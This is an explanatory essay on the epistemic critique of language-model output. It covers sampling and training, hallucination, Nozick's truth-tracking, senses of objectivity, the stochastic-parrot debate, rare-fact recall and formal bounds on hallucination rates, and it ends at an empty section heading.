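# Machine-Generated Text as a Source of Truth: The Epistemic Critique and the Evidence

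## How a language model writes, and what it would mean to track truth

A large language model is a computer program that writes text using patterns it learned from an enormous body of existing writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are services that run on such programs. People ask them about medicine, law, history and the news, and get back prose that reads like an encyclopedia entry. Critics object that readers take this prose for objective knowledge, although the program picks its words by how likely they are as text. Judging that objection requires some understanding of how the program works and some care with words such as "true", "objective" and "authoritative".

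### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four or five. Given a stretch of text, called the context, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example where each city's name is a single token, the context is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2. The remaining 0.1 is spread over thousands of other tokens. These include "Melbourne", but also "a", "home" and "not", because many ordinary sentences begin this way and continue with something other than a city's name.

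To write, the program has to choose. The usual method is sampling, a random draw in which each token's chance equals its probability. Out of a thousand runs from this context, about 700 would continue with "Canberra" and about 200 with "Sydney". The program adds the chosen token to the context, computes a fresh set of probabilities, draws again, and carries on until it draws a marker that ends the text. The Stanford lecture slides *Introduction to Large Language Models* describe much older and simpler language models in the same terms: they too assign probabilities to sequences of words and write by sampling. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps,

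$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $c$ is the context and $w_t$ the token at step $t$. If a full stop has probability 0.5 after "Canberra", then "Canberra" followed by a full stop has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

Whoever runs the model can also adjust the draw. A setting called temperature, $T$, raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" are 3.5 to 1. At $T = 0.5$ they become 3.5², or about 12 to 1, and at $T = 2$ they shrink to less than 2 to 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the most likely token every time, and all thousand runs produce "Canberra".

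### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, a computer runs the model over a vast collection of text and keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The penalty at each step is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the invented example, the penalty is 0.36 if the page continues with "Canberra" and 1.61 if it continues with "Sydney". The penalty depends only on the words on the page, so it is calculated the same way whether the page is right or wrong.

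The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions, and may well continue a question with another question. Post-training changes that, partly by repeating the same exercise on a smaller collection of good responses to instructions. In another part, the model produces whole answers, which are scored either by a second model that imitates human raters or by an automatic check, such as running code against tests. Training then shifts the parameters towards answers that score well. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that, because the reward attaches to single answers, the model maximises it by putting all the probability on the best one. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model.

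Retrieval adds information to the model's context without changing its parameters. Before the model begins to answer, the service searches the web or a private collection and places what it finds in the context. With an atlas entry for Australia in the context, the probability of "Canberra" might rise from 0.7 to 0.99. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes how retrieval can seem to work, because a document is in the context, yet fail to supply the information the model needs. The index may be out of date, the system may have cut the relevant passage in half, or the search may return a passage with wording similar to the question but unrelated content.

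A plausible but false statement from a language model is called a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way and notes that it has little in common with the human perceptual experience. An older sense of the term causes some confusion. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source text, and summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it happened to be true. The difference between support and truth matters when a model answers from retrieved documents. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "the capital is Canberra", which is true but ungrounded if nothing in the supplied evidence supports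 it. An answer that faithfully repeats a wrong document is grounded but false.

### What the 0.7 measures

The 0.7 is the probability that "Canberra" is the next word after those five words, not the probability that Canberra is the capital. At a low enough temperature, the model writes "Canberra" every time, although nobody has learned anything new about Australia. Adding "Many tourists wrongly believe that" to the front will make a good model move most of the probability to "Sydney", because such sentences usually continue that way. "Canberra, of course" makes the same claim as "Canberra" but has a far lower probability because it is a longer string. The probability given to "a" and "home" does not reflect any doubt about the capital.

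Under certain conditions, though, the number can also serve as the probability that the answer is right. First, different wordings of the same answer have to count together. A model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add up the probabilities of all the strings that give the same answer. (A multiple-choice question doesn't need this step, because the entire response is a single letter.) Second, the model has to be right about 70% of the time on questions where its top answer gets a total of 70%. If the same holds at every level of its confidence, the model is calibrated, and someone who knows nothing else about the question can reasonably read 0.7 as a 70% chance that the answer is right. Whether actual models are calibrated has to be measured. Even when they are, calibration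 describes a whole set of questions, and the model may be unsure about one that any Australian could answer with certainty.

The purpose of the text also matters. Wagner and Abend argue that frequencies in text match frequencies in the world only if the text faithfully reports events in the proportions in which they occur. People do not write that way. They seldom mention that a banana is yellow, presumably because everyone knows, and Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which language models tended towards green as the colour of bananas.

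A request for a prediction distorts token probabilities in a different way. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone asks the model to call the next toss. The best policy is to answer "heads" with probability 1, which will be right 60% of the time. That probability is correct for the task but useless as an estimate of the coin's bias. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model state it in the answer ("about 60%") instead of reading it off the token probabilities. The stated figure may still be wrong, but it is an estimate of the event's probability.

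### Nozick's two conditions

An answer can be true by luck. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a way to tell knowledge from luck in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), abridged in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988). On his account, a person who knows something has a true belief that meets two further conditions. If the belief were false, the person would not hold it (sensitivity), and if it were true, the person would hold it (adherence). A belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth.

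Both conditions concern situations close to the actual one, not every conceivable situation. The second therefore requires more than that the thing is true and the person believes it. The person must also believe it in close situations where it is still true. In one of Nozick's examples, Henry drives past a real barn and believes it is a barn, but the region is full of papier-mâché imitations. Had there been no barn on that spot, there might well have been an imitation, and Henry would have believed the same, so his belief is not sensitive. In another example, somebody kills a country's dictator. The first edition of the newspapers reports it, and every later edition falsely denies it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. That belief does not adhere, because in a slightly different situation the person would read a later edition and give the belief up.

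Whether a language model has beliefs is a question of its own, and the conditions can do without it if "gives the answer" takes the place of "believes". An answer then tracks the truth if it is right and would have been different had the facts been different. Adherence adds that the model would still give the right answer after a small change in circumstances, such as a rewording of the question or another random draw. (Reynolds also writes of "truth-tracking", but means something looser by it: a pattern of support that makes success likely across related cases.)

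Canberra is nearly an easy case. Australia's parliament chose the town of Dalgety as the site of the capital in 1904 and switched to the Canberra area in 1908. Had it kept to Dalgety, a century of atlases, statutes and news reports would name Dalgety, and a model that learned from them would very probably do so too. The model's answer is therefore sensitive to the truth, even though the model has no contact with Australia, because its training texts came from people who observed, recorded and corrected one another. Reynolds calls this inherited connection "derivative answerability" and requires that the corrections that shaped the texts were made against the facts, because a large body of propaganda leaves equally durable traces. Adherence is less secure in the invented example. "Canberra" has a probability of 0.7, so about three draws in ten select something else, and two of those produce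 "Sydney". The same model meets the adherence condition at a temperature near zero.

A model can give a birthday for an obscure person even if the date appears nowhere in its training text, because dates normally follow a phrase like "Her birthday is". Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. Even if a fourth attempt had given the right date, the answer would not have been sensitive, because the model would have been the same had the birthday fallen a week later. It would not have adhered either, as the other attempts show. If the date had appeared on a few web pages and influenced the model's parameters, a correct answer could have been sensitive and adherent, but a reader would see no difference between the two answers.

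A model's answer can also fail to track the truth when a fact changes after training ends. If a town elects a new mayor a month after the last document in the training text, the model still names the old one. That answer is false, though it was once true and perhaps tracked the truth. If the old mayor narrowly wins instead, the model's answer is correct, but it would have given the same name had the challenger won. The answer is true without tracking the truth, like a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Reynolds's account explains why this happens. Once training has fixed the parameters, later changes in the world cannot affect the output. Retrieval can change this, provided that the search finds a current page and the model uses it.

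The mayor example also shows why "would have been different had the facts been different" needs careful reading. If Australia moved its capital tonight, the model would still produce "Canberra" tomorrow. On Nozick's account, that does not count against the Canberra answer, because capitals rarely move and the situation is therefore remote. But elections do change mayors, so the situation in which the challenger wins is close.

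### "Objective" and "authoritative"

The historian of science Lorraine Daston calls our use of the word "objectivity" "hopelessly but revealingly confused". *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective* (Daston, 1992) separates three meanings of the word, each with its own history.

In one sense, an objective statement is a correct one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes this sense as faithfulness to facts and notes that "objective" is then a success word. A false claim is not objective in this sense, however careful its author.

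People also call a statement objective when it is free of any viewpoint. In the encyclopedia's example, a resident of Durham in the north of England may find a day hot and a visitor from Mexico may find it cold, but both will accept that it was 21°C. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called this ideal "the view from nowhere". Daston links its rise in nineteenth-century science to the need to communicate across borders and levels of training, and remarks that it can reduce accuracy. Removing observers' individual peculiarities removes an unusually sharp eye for a faint glow as well as slow reactions.

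The last meaning concerns how a result came about. Daston and Peter Galison called the ideal of replacing personal judgement with an impersonal routine "mechanical objectivity". In his chapter in *Objectivity in Science* (2015), Galison sums it up as a "will to will-lessness" and describes Otto Funke, a Leipzig physiologist who drew crystals for a scientific atlas in the 1850s. Funke included the yellowed edges and distorted corners that the microscope produced, although he knew that the crystals did not look like that. His drawings were objective in the mechanical sense because he chose not to correct them.

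So a text can be objective in one sense and not in another. The same arithmetic produces a sampled answer whoever asks, and nobody picks its words, which makes the process fairly impersonal. But people selected the training text and rated the answers, so it is debatable how far "mechanical" fits. Even a wholly impersonal procedure leaves the other two questions open. In the invented example, the same procedure yields "Canberra" 700 times and "Sydney" 200 times.

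Readers treat a text as authoritative when they believe a statement because it appears there, without checking its basis. A passenger who reads 9:14 on a timetable and walks to the platform is treating the timetable this way, but would not be, or not fully, if they called the station first. This definition describes the reader's behavior and leaves open whether the text deserves to be believed. Philosophers disagree about what would make it deserving. Authority also varies by subject, so a good atlas can be an authority on capitals but not on tomorrow's weather.

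Impersonal procedures have long carried authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust in mechanical procedures replaced trust in individual scientists when science grew too large for its members to know one another. In *Trust in Numbers*, which the encyclopedia discusses, the historian Theodore Porter similarly found that administrators too weak to defend their experts' judgement turned to figures, which the public could inspect.

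A search engine leaves much of this work to its users, who see a list of documents and decide which to believe. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) contrasts that list with a language model's single fluent answer, in which readers can no longer see how the sources differ. They are left to decide only whether to accept the answer.

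## The argument that probable text is passed off as knowledge

In January 2026, Pope Leo XIV, in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, warned that systems which "present statistical probability as knowledge" offer approximations of the truth at best, and sometimes outright delusions. The message, written for a Catholic day devoted to the media, also criticises people who treat AI as an "oracle" and urges them to check independently any sources it gives. Computer scientists have argued along similar lines since before ChatGPT existed. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

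1. The system selects text by likelihood.
2. Likelihood and truth come apart.
3. Nothing in the system marks where they come apart.
4. The output has the form of knowledge.
5. Readers believe it accordingly.

The critics conclude that the authority readers give to the text is unwarranted.

That conclusion needs the further assumption that readers are entitled to believe a source only if something catches its errors or keeps them rare. Something outside the model could do this. If a publisher checked every answer before releasing it, all five premises could be true and readers would still be right to trust what they read.

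The argument also works only if "likelihood" means the same thing in its first two premises. How often people write something is a poor guide to whether it is true, as Wagner and Abend's green bananas show. But ChatGPT chooses words using the model's own probabilities, which reflect post-training as well as how often people write something. Suppose most web pages about a drug give an outdated dose, and post-training raises the probability of the current dose to 0.95. The system would still select text by likelihood, but the most likely answer would be correct.

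The model's own probabilities can also differ from the truth, and one draw in twenty would still give something other than the current dose. How often this happens has to be measured. The argument supports the claim that probability and truth can differ, but not the stronger claim that they are unrelated. Even the Pope's "at best" goes too far, since "Canberra" is the correct name of Australia's capital, not an approximation of the truth.

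### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) give a reason to accept the third premise. They separate form, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, from meaning, which they define as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. "Open the window!" is about a window, which is not itself language. A system that learns only from form has the expressions but not what speakers intend to communicate with them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation between the two.

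They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

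The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similarly worded messages. The reply satisfies A, but only because A reads meaning into it. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same request.

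A current chatbot would give A sensible advice. This may be because a language model learns from a large share of everything people have written, including advice about bears, while the octopus heard only two people chatting. It may also be because current models no longer learn from form alone. Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained only to predict strings of text, which today means base models. They also discuss computer programs, whose meaning they take to be the relation between inputs and outputs, and imagine a model that sees a great deal of code but never what the code does. Code tests in post-training supply some of that missing information. So even if the argument is sound, it does not settle what a finished product can learn.

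Bender and Koller's argument is also about meaning, and a speaker can understand a sentence perfectly and still be wrong. They warn against confusing what speakers intend with the facts, since speakers make mistakes and tell lies. Their argument bears on truth indirectly, in that a system with no link between words and things has nothing to check its words against.

The best-known phrase for this argument is "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means random. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without any reference to meaning. Emily Bender's *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (2026) stands by the phrase as one of several attempts to make vivid what these models do, and mentions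 a later one, "synthetic text extruding machine".

In the 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues add that people make sense of a text by forming a picture of who wrote it and why, even when no one did. Coherence, they write, is "in the eye of the beholder", so fluency can hide serious errors. In one case they cite, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, a machine translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

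Critics also object that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for its truth. This objection would apply equally to an anonymous leaflet, since it does not depend on how the program picks its words. A newspaper or hospital that publishes machine text under its own name can address the objection without changing the program, by accepting responsibility for the text.

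### Replies to the parrot

One reply comes from historians. *Mapping Latent Spaces*, an essay in Princeton's *Startwords*, points out that they routinely find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, none of which had a single author with a clear purpose. This is a fair answer to the claim that text needs an intention behind it to be meaningful. It does little to support the authority of machine text, because people don't rely on nursery rhymes for facts such as drug doses.

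Kalai and colleagues dispute the idea that predicting the next word is itself the problem. They write that, from a purely statistical perspective, it is no more significant than the fact that human speakers also produce one word at a time. A witness who says "the car was red" says "the" first, but we can't judge the witness's reliability from that. The comparison covers only the order in which words are produced, not how people and models choose them. Kalai and colleagues still trace many errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, which would cause errors even if the model produced whole paragraphs at once.

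A more basic reply is that the task a system is trained on does not determine what it has to learn to do the task well. Suppose a training text contains 50,000 of the 810,000 possible sums of two three-digit numbers. A model that has only memorised these sums has to guess the answer to any other, and guessing blindly among ten digits gives an average loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, per digit. A model whose parameters carry out addition has almost no loss. Training therefore favours addition, although its only objective is next-token prediction.

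The training task does not guarantee that a model will learn addition, however. A model may instead learn a shortcut, such as getting the last digit right and guessing the others, and early language models did learn similar shortcuts. Bender and Koller describe a test of reasoning about arguments on which BERT, a well-known model from 2018, did surprisingly well. Its score fell to chance when other researchers added examples that negated one part of the original, so that particular words no longer indicated the answer. Training can produce either a shortcut or the intended skill, and only experiments can show which one a particular model has learned.

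### Following the rules of an invented language

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They tested the claim that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything a model does. They say people often read this strong claim into the phrase "stochastic parrots". They described the rules of an invented language in ordinary English, gave no examples, and asked models for text that follows the rules. The correct answers look very unlike normal writing, so patterns learned from normal writing should mostly produce wrong answers.

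The study used five set-ups: GPT-4o, the Chinese model Qwen with and without written-out reasoning before its answer, the open model OLMo, and Llama as a base model. Each produced 50 answers per task. A search of eight large training collections for 19 strings from the prompts and answers found only one, in unrelated contexts. This makes it unlikely that the models had simply memorised the answers, but does not rule it out.

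In the simplest tasks, models wrote a short story under three conditions. The baseline prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second prompt also listed letter pairs that are rare in English, but still asked for an ordinary story. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely echoed their prompts, the share of rare pairs would be similar in the second and third conditions. For GPT-4o, the median share was zero in the baseline, 0.2% in the second condition, and 57% in the third. For Llama, it stayed close to zero in all three, with no reliable difference between the second and third.

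Another task was to add an irrelevant second verb, marked with the ending -qw, next to each main verb. A revised prompt required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. In all five set-ups, the paired verbs were less similar in meaning under the revised prompt. This is harder to explain by surface habit, because verbs that occur close together in normal English are usually related.

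The translation tasks had an answer key. One task used two invented systems that marked tense with the same three endings. In the first, -qw, -jx and -kz marked past, present and future. In the second, -jx marked the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so copying the endings would put every verb in the wrong tense. All five set-ups came closer to the key than random strings did. A harder task required answers that shared no characters with the prompt and consisted mostly of numbers and punctuation. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen with written-out reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen occasionally matched the key exactly.

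These results refute the strong claim, since one clear exception is enough to do so. Zimmerman and colleagues call their finding an existence proof and say it does not show human-like understanding or reasoning. The sharp drop on the hardest task also suggests that familiar forms still strongly influence what a model writes.

The evidence is weaker against Bender and Koller, whose argument covers only systems that learn solely by predicting text. Llama was the only base model in the study and gave the weakest results, though it responded to the revised verb instruction and beat random strings on the easier translation. The invented language also has no facts to get right, so a model can apply every rule correctly and still have no way of telling a true statement about Australia from a false one.

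### The random walk and "Epistemia"

In December 2025, Quattrociocchi and colleagues restated the critique mathematically. They model the vocabulary as a network in which each token is a point and each arrow carries the probability of moving to the next token. An answer is a random walk through this network. In their view, nothing directs the walk toward truth, and there is "no internal symmetry break" between true and false continuations, because both come from the same distribution. An answer is correct when the probabilities happen to match the facts, or when something outside the model constrains it.

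The picture would support this only if the arrows depended on the current token alone. The walk would then be hopeless at arithmetic. For example, 17 × 24 = 408 and 17 × 25 = 425, so the 4 must be followed by 0 in one case and 2 in the other, and the 4 alone doesn't determine which. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do let the probabilities depend on the whole preceding text, as in real language models, but then the picture fits any program that writes text. Kalai and colleagues note that every probability distribution over texts implies a set of probabilities for the next word. Even a pocket calculator that prints one digit at a time takes a walk of this kind, with a probability of 1 on the correct digit at every step.

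The drawing of the calculator's network would not distinguish true answers from false ones. The answers are right because of the arithmetic that sets the probabilities. The random-walk picture leaves out how a program arrives at its probabilities, so it cannot show whether anything in that process responds to truth. That is an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by looking for such a signal in a model's internal activity.

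Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a second line of argument, which compares how people and language models arrive at a judgement. They identify seven "fault lines":

| Fault line | People | Language models, in their account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text |
| Parsing | Make out objects, people and intentions | Cut text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of physics and other minds | Use statistical associations |
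| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and what would happen otherwise | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Have morals, an identity and something at stake | Have nothing at stake |

Many of these differences are real, but they do not show that a model's answers are unreliable. A pocket calculator has no perceptions, memories, goals or doubts, yet its sums are correct. The entries on causality and metacognition are more relevant, because they imply specific failures that researchers can test for. "Must always produce an output" is true only in a weak sense, since the output can be "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that this sentence is just another string of words, with no internal sense of uncertainty behind it.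 If that were so, models would say it no more often on questions they would otherwise get wrong than on ones they would get right, which researchers can also test.

They call the overall result "Epistemia", the condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". The reader gets an answer and a feeling of knowing, though no one has weighed the evidence. They add that Epistemia persists regardless of error rates, even when the answers are accurate. They consider web search and other tools only a partial remedy, which may make the problem worse by making the text more persuasive. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 document on human and artificial intelligence, similarly objects that the AI field judges a system's intelligence by whether its responses are appropriate, regardless of how the system produces them.

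If accuracy makes no difference, the complaint is that readers skip the work of evaluation, rather than that probable text is often false. Readers skip that work with an atlas too, which we accept because editors and surveyors did it beforehand. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would answer that a language model has no mechanism for checking or revising what it produces. Whether readers are wrong to rely on it then depends on whether anything else can take the place of those checks, and the obvious candidate is a good track record.

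### Why a high score is not enough

A program can have an excellent track record and still give readers no reason to believe a particular answer. If a disease affects one person in a thousand, a program that answers "no" to everyone who asks whether they have it is right 99.9% of the time. But a patient learns nothing from this answer, because the program would have given the same one to someone who was ill. In Nozick's terms, the answer is not sensitive to the truth.

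An average can also hide large differences between questions. Suppose a model answers 950 out of 1,000 questions correctly, or 95%. On 900 common questions it gets 891 right, or 99%, and on 100 obscure ones it gets 59 right, or 59%. Someone with an obscure question who relies on the advertised 95% is badly misled, although the figure is accurate. They need the score for questions like theirs and some way to recognise that their question is obscure.

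Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that better scores can make the problem worse, because as a system's overall accuracy rises, people come to treat each answer as reliable and check less often, so the remaining errors do more damage. They call this the "accuracy paradox", and note that an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% would still cause serious difficulty in law or medicine, where readers struggle to tell which answers are wrong. But theirs is a legal and conceptual paper, and the paradox does not follow from the arithmetic alone. If errors fall from 10% to 1% while the share of answers that people check falls from 80% to 40%, the share of answers that are both wrong and unchecked drops from 2% to 0.6%. The harm would grow only if checking fell faster than accuracy improved, or if people started relying on the system for more important decisions.

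## Why learning from text yields both truths and falsehoods

Pretraining doesn't label which sentences are true, yet language models rarely get a country's capital wrong, largely because texts about capitals agree with each other. Models learn many falsehoods through the same process.

Suppose 100 web pages give the year a bridge opened. Ninety give 1932, the correct year, and ten give 1923. The usual training penalty for each page is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the year on that page. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups of pages, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.33, when the model assigns 1932 a probability of 0.9. A probability of 0.99 would be closer to the truth but would raise the average penalty to 0.47, because the penalty on each of the ten incorrect pages would be 4.6. Training therefore pulls the probabilities towards each year's share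 of the pages, regardless of which year is correct.

Learning from text still often favours the truth, because people who know when the bridge opened all write the same year, while people who get it wrong tend to make different mistakes. If 40 of 100 pages give the right year and the other 60 are spread evenly over six wrong years, the right year has a probability of 0.4 and each wrong year 0.1. At a temperature near zero, the model will then always produce the right year. But if all 60 mistaken pages had copied the same misprint, it would always produce the misprint.

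### Rare facts

When only two pages mention a bridge, a model has much less text from which to learn about it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that training adjusts a model's parameters often and consistently for common facts, but seldom and erratically for rare ones. With a rare fact, the model can often get a lower penalty by favouring a generic continuation over the correct name.

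Outsiders can seldom measure this effect, because companies rarely publish their training text. Nanochat, a family of small models, is an exception because it was trained on an open collection of 97 million web documents. For *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched that collection for the answers to about 14,000 questions and used another language model to discard accidental matches. The two larger sizes of nanochat were more than twice as accurate when the answer was in 51 or more documents as when it was in one to five. When the search found no supporting document, a model with 1.9 billion parameters got only about 1% of answers right. The smallest size, with 561 million parameters, got almost every answer wrong, however common the answer was in the collection.

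Gu and colleagues also put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. On one set of questions, this raised the accuracy of the 1.9-billion-parameter models from about 20% to about 50%. Frequency then mattered less, but the models were still right more often when the answer was common in the training text. The frequency counts are rough, since the search returned at most 100 documents per question. Questions about much-discussed subjects may also be easier for other reasons.

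Earlier research summarised in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) found that larger models do not remove the gap. But in the strongest models, the cause may have changed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, and counted the fact as "encoded" if the model usually supplied it. They then asked about the fact without the passage, using four differently worded questions, and counted it as known only if the model usually got all four right.

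Google's Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without written-out reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Reasoning before answering added 11.3 percentage points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones. Page visits only approximate how often a fact appears in training text, and even the rare facts were not very obscure, since they appeared in Wikipedia. Even so, a wrong answer from such a model does not show that the fact is missing from its parameters.

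GPT-5 also gave correct answers for 82.9% of encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the original text, but for 74% when they reversed it. For example, a model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name the band when the question gives the club. In Nozick's terms, some correct answers do not adhere to the truth, because the model fails when the question changes slightly. However, reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, which suggests that models can pick out some answers they fail to produce.

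### Missing facts and the Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining tends to produce errors about facts missing from the training text, even if every sentence in that text is true. A program could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know" or by only reciting its training documents. But it would then fail to match the wider distribution of text that those documents were drawn from, which is the aim of pretraining.

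The proof compares writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true, a task Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". They start from a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. Half of the test items are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the distribution of text, and the rest are errors, all equally likely to be drawn.

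Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors in the set, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem then says:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
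- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the model misjudges.
- $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- $\delta$ concerns the statements to which the model gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. It is the difference between how often the model writes such statements and how often they occur in the distribution of text.

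The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration. Pretraining should keep it small, because if the model gave these statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling that probability down or up would reduce the training penalty.

The factor of 2 arises because false statements make up only half the test. Since they are equally likely, each one the model accepts adds $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. But the model writes each of these accepted statements with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so each adds more than twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$.

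Suppose the model rejects true statements that make up 30% of the text. This adds 15% to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. If $\delta$ is zero, statements the model would reject also make up 30% of its output. True statements can account for only a little of that 30%, since each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest must be errors.

Birthdays are a useful example because they follow no pattern. Take 1,000 people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. Ignoring leap years, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. With no information about these birthdays, the model gives each statement a probability of 1/365,000. This is below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model classifies them all as errors. It is wrong only about the valid statements, which makes $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ one half and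 $\delta$ zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

If the model had learned 500 of the birthdays, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ would fall to one quarter and the lower limit to 49.7%.

### Facts that appear once

Nobody can directly count the facts missing from a collection of text, so Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The number of things seen only once is a guide to how many remain unseen. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the notebook, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

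The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays are mentioned only once, about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. A calibrated base model will get nearly all of these questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

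The exact bound also subtracts some corrections. It appears both in the original paper and in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026):

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s \;-\; \delta \;-\; \frac{2}{w} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them whose question is answered nowhere else in the data, and $w$ is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%, provided that the right answers are random and independent. For birthdays, $2/w$ is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The last term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million. If $s$ is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of about 8% for the smaller collection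 and 18% for the larger.

National capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, so the share seen once is zero and the theorem does not imply that a model must make errors about them. Books and articles also tend to be mentioned in several places, yet language models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the share seen once does not explain these errors, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

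Models sometimes make errors even when the question contains all the information needed to answer it. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out in its written reasoning and correctly answered 1.

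### Tests of the bound and ways around it

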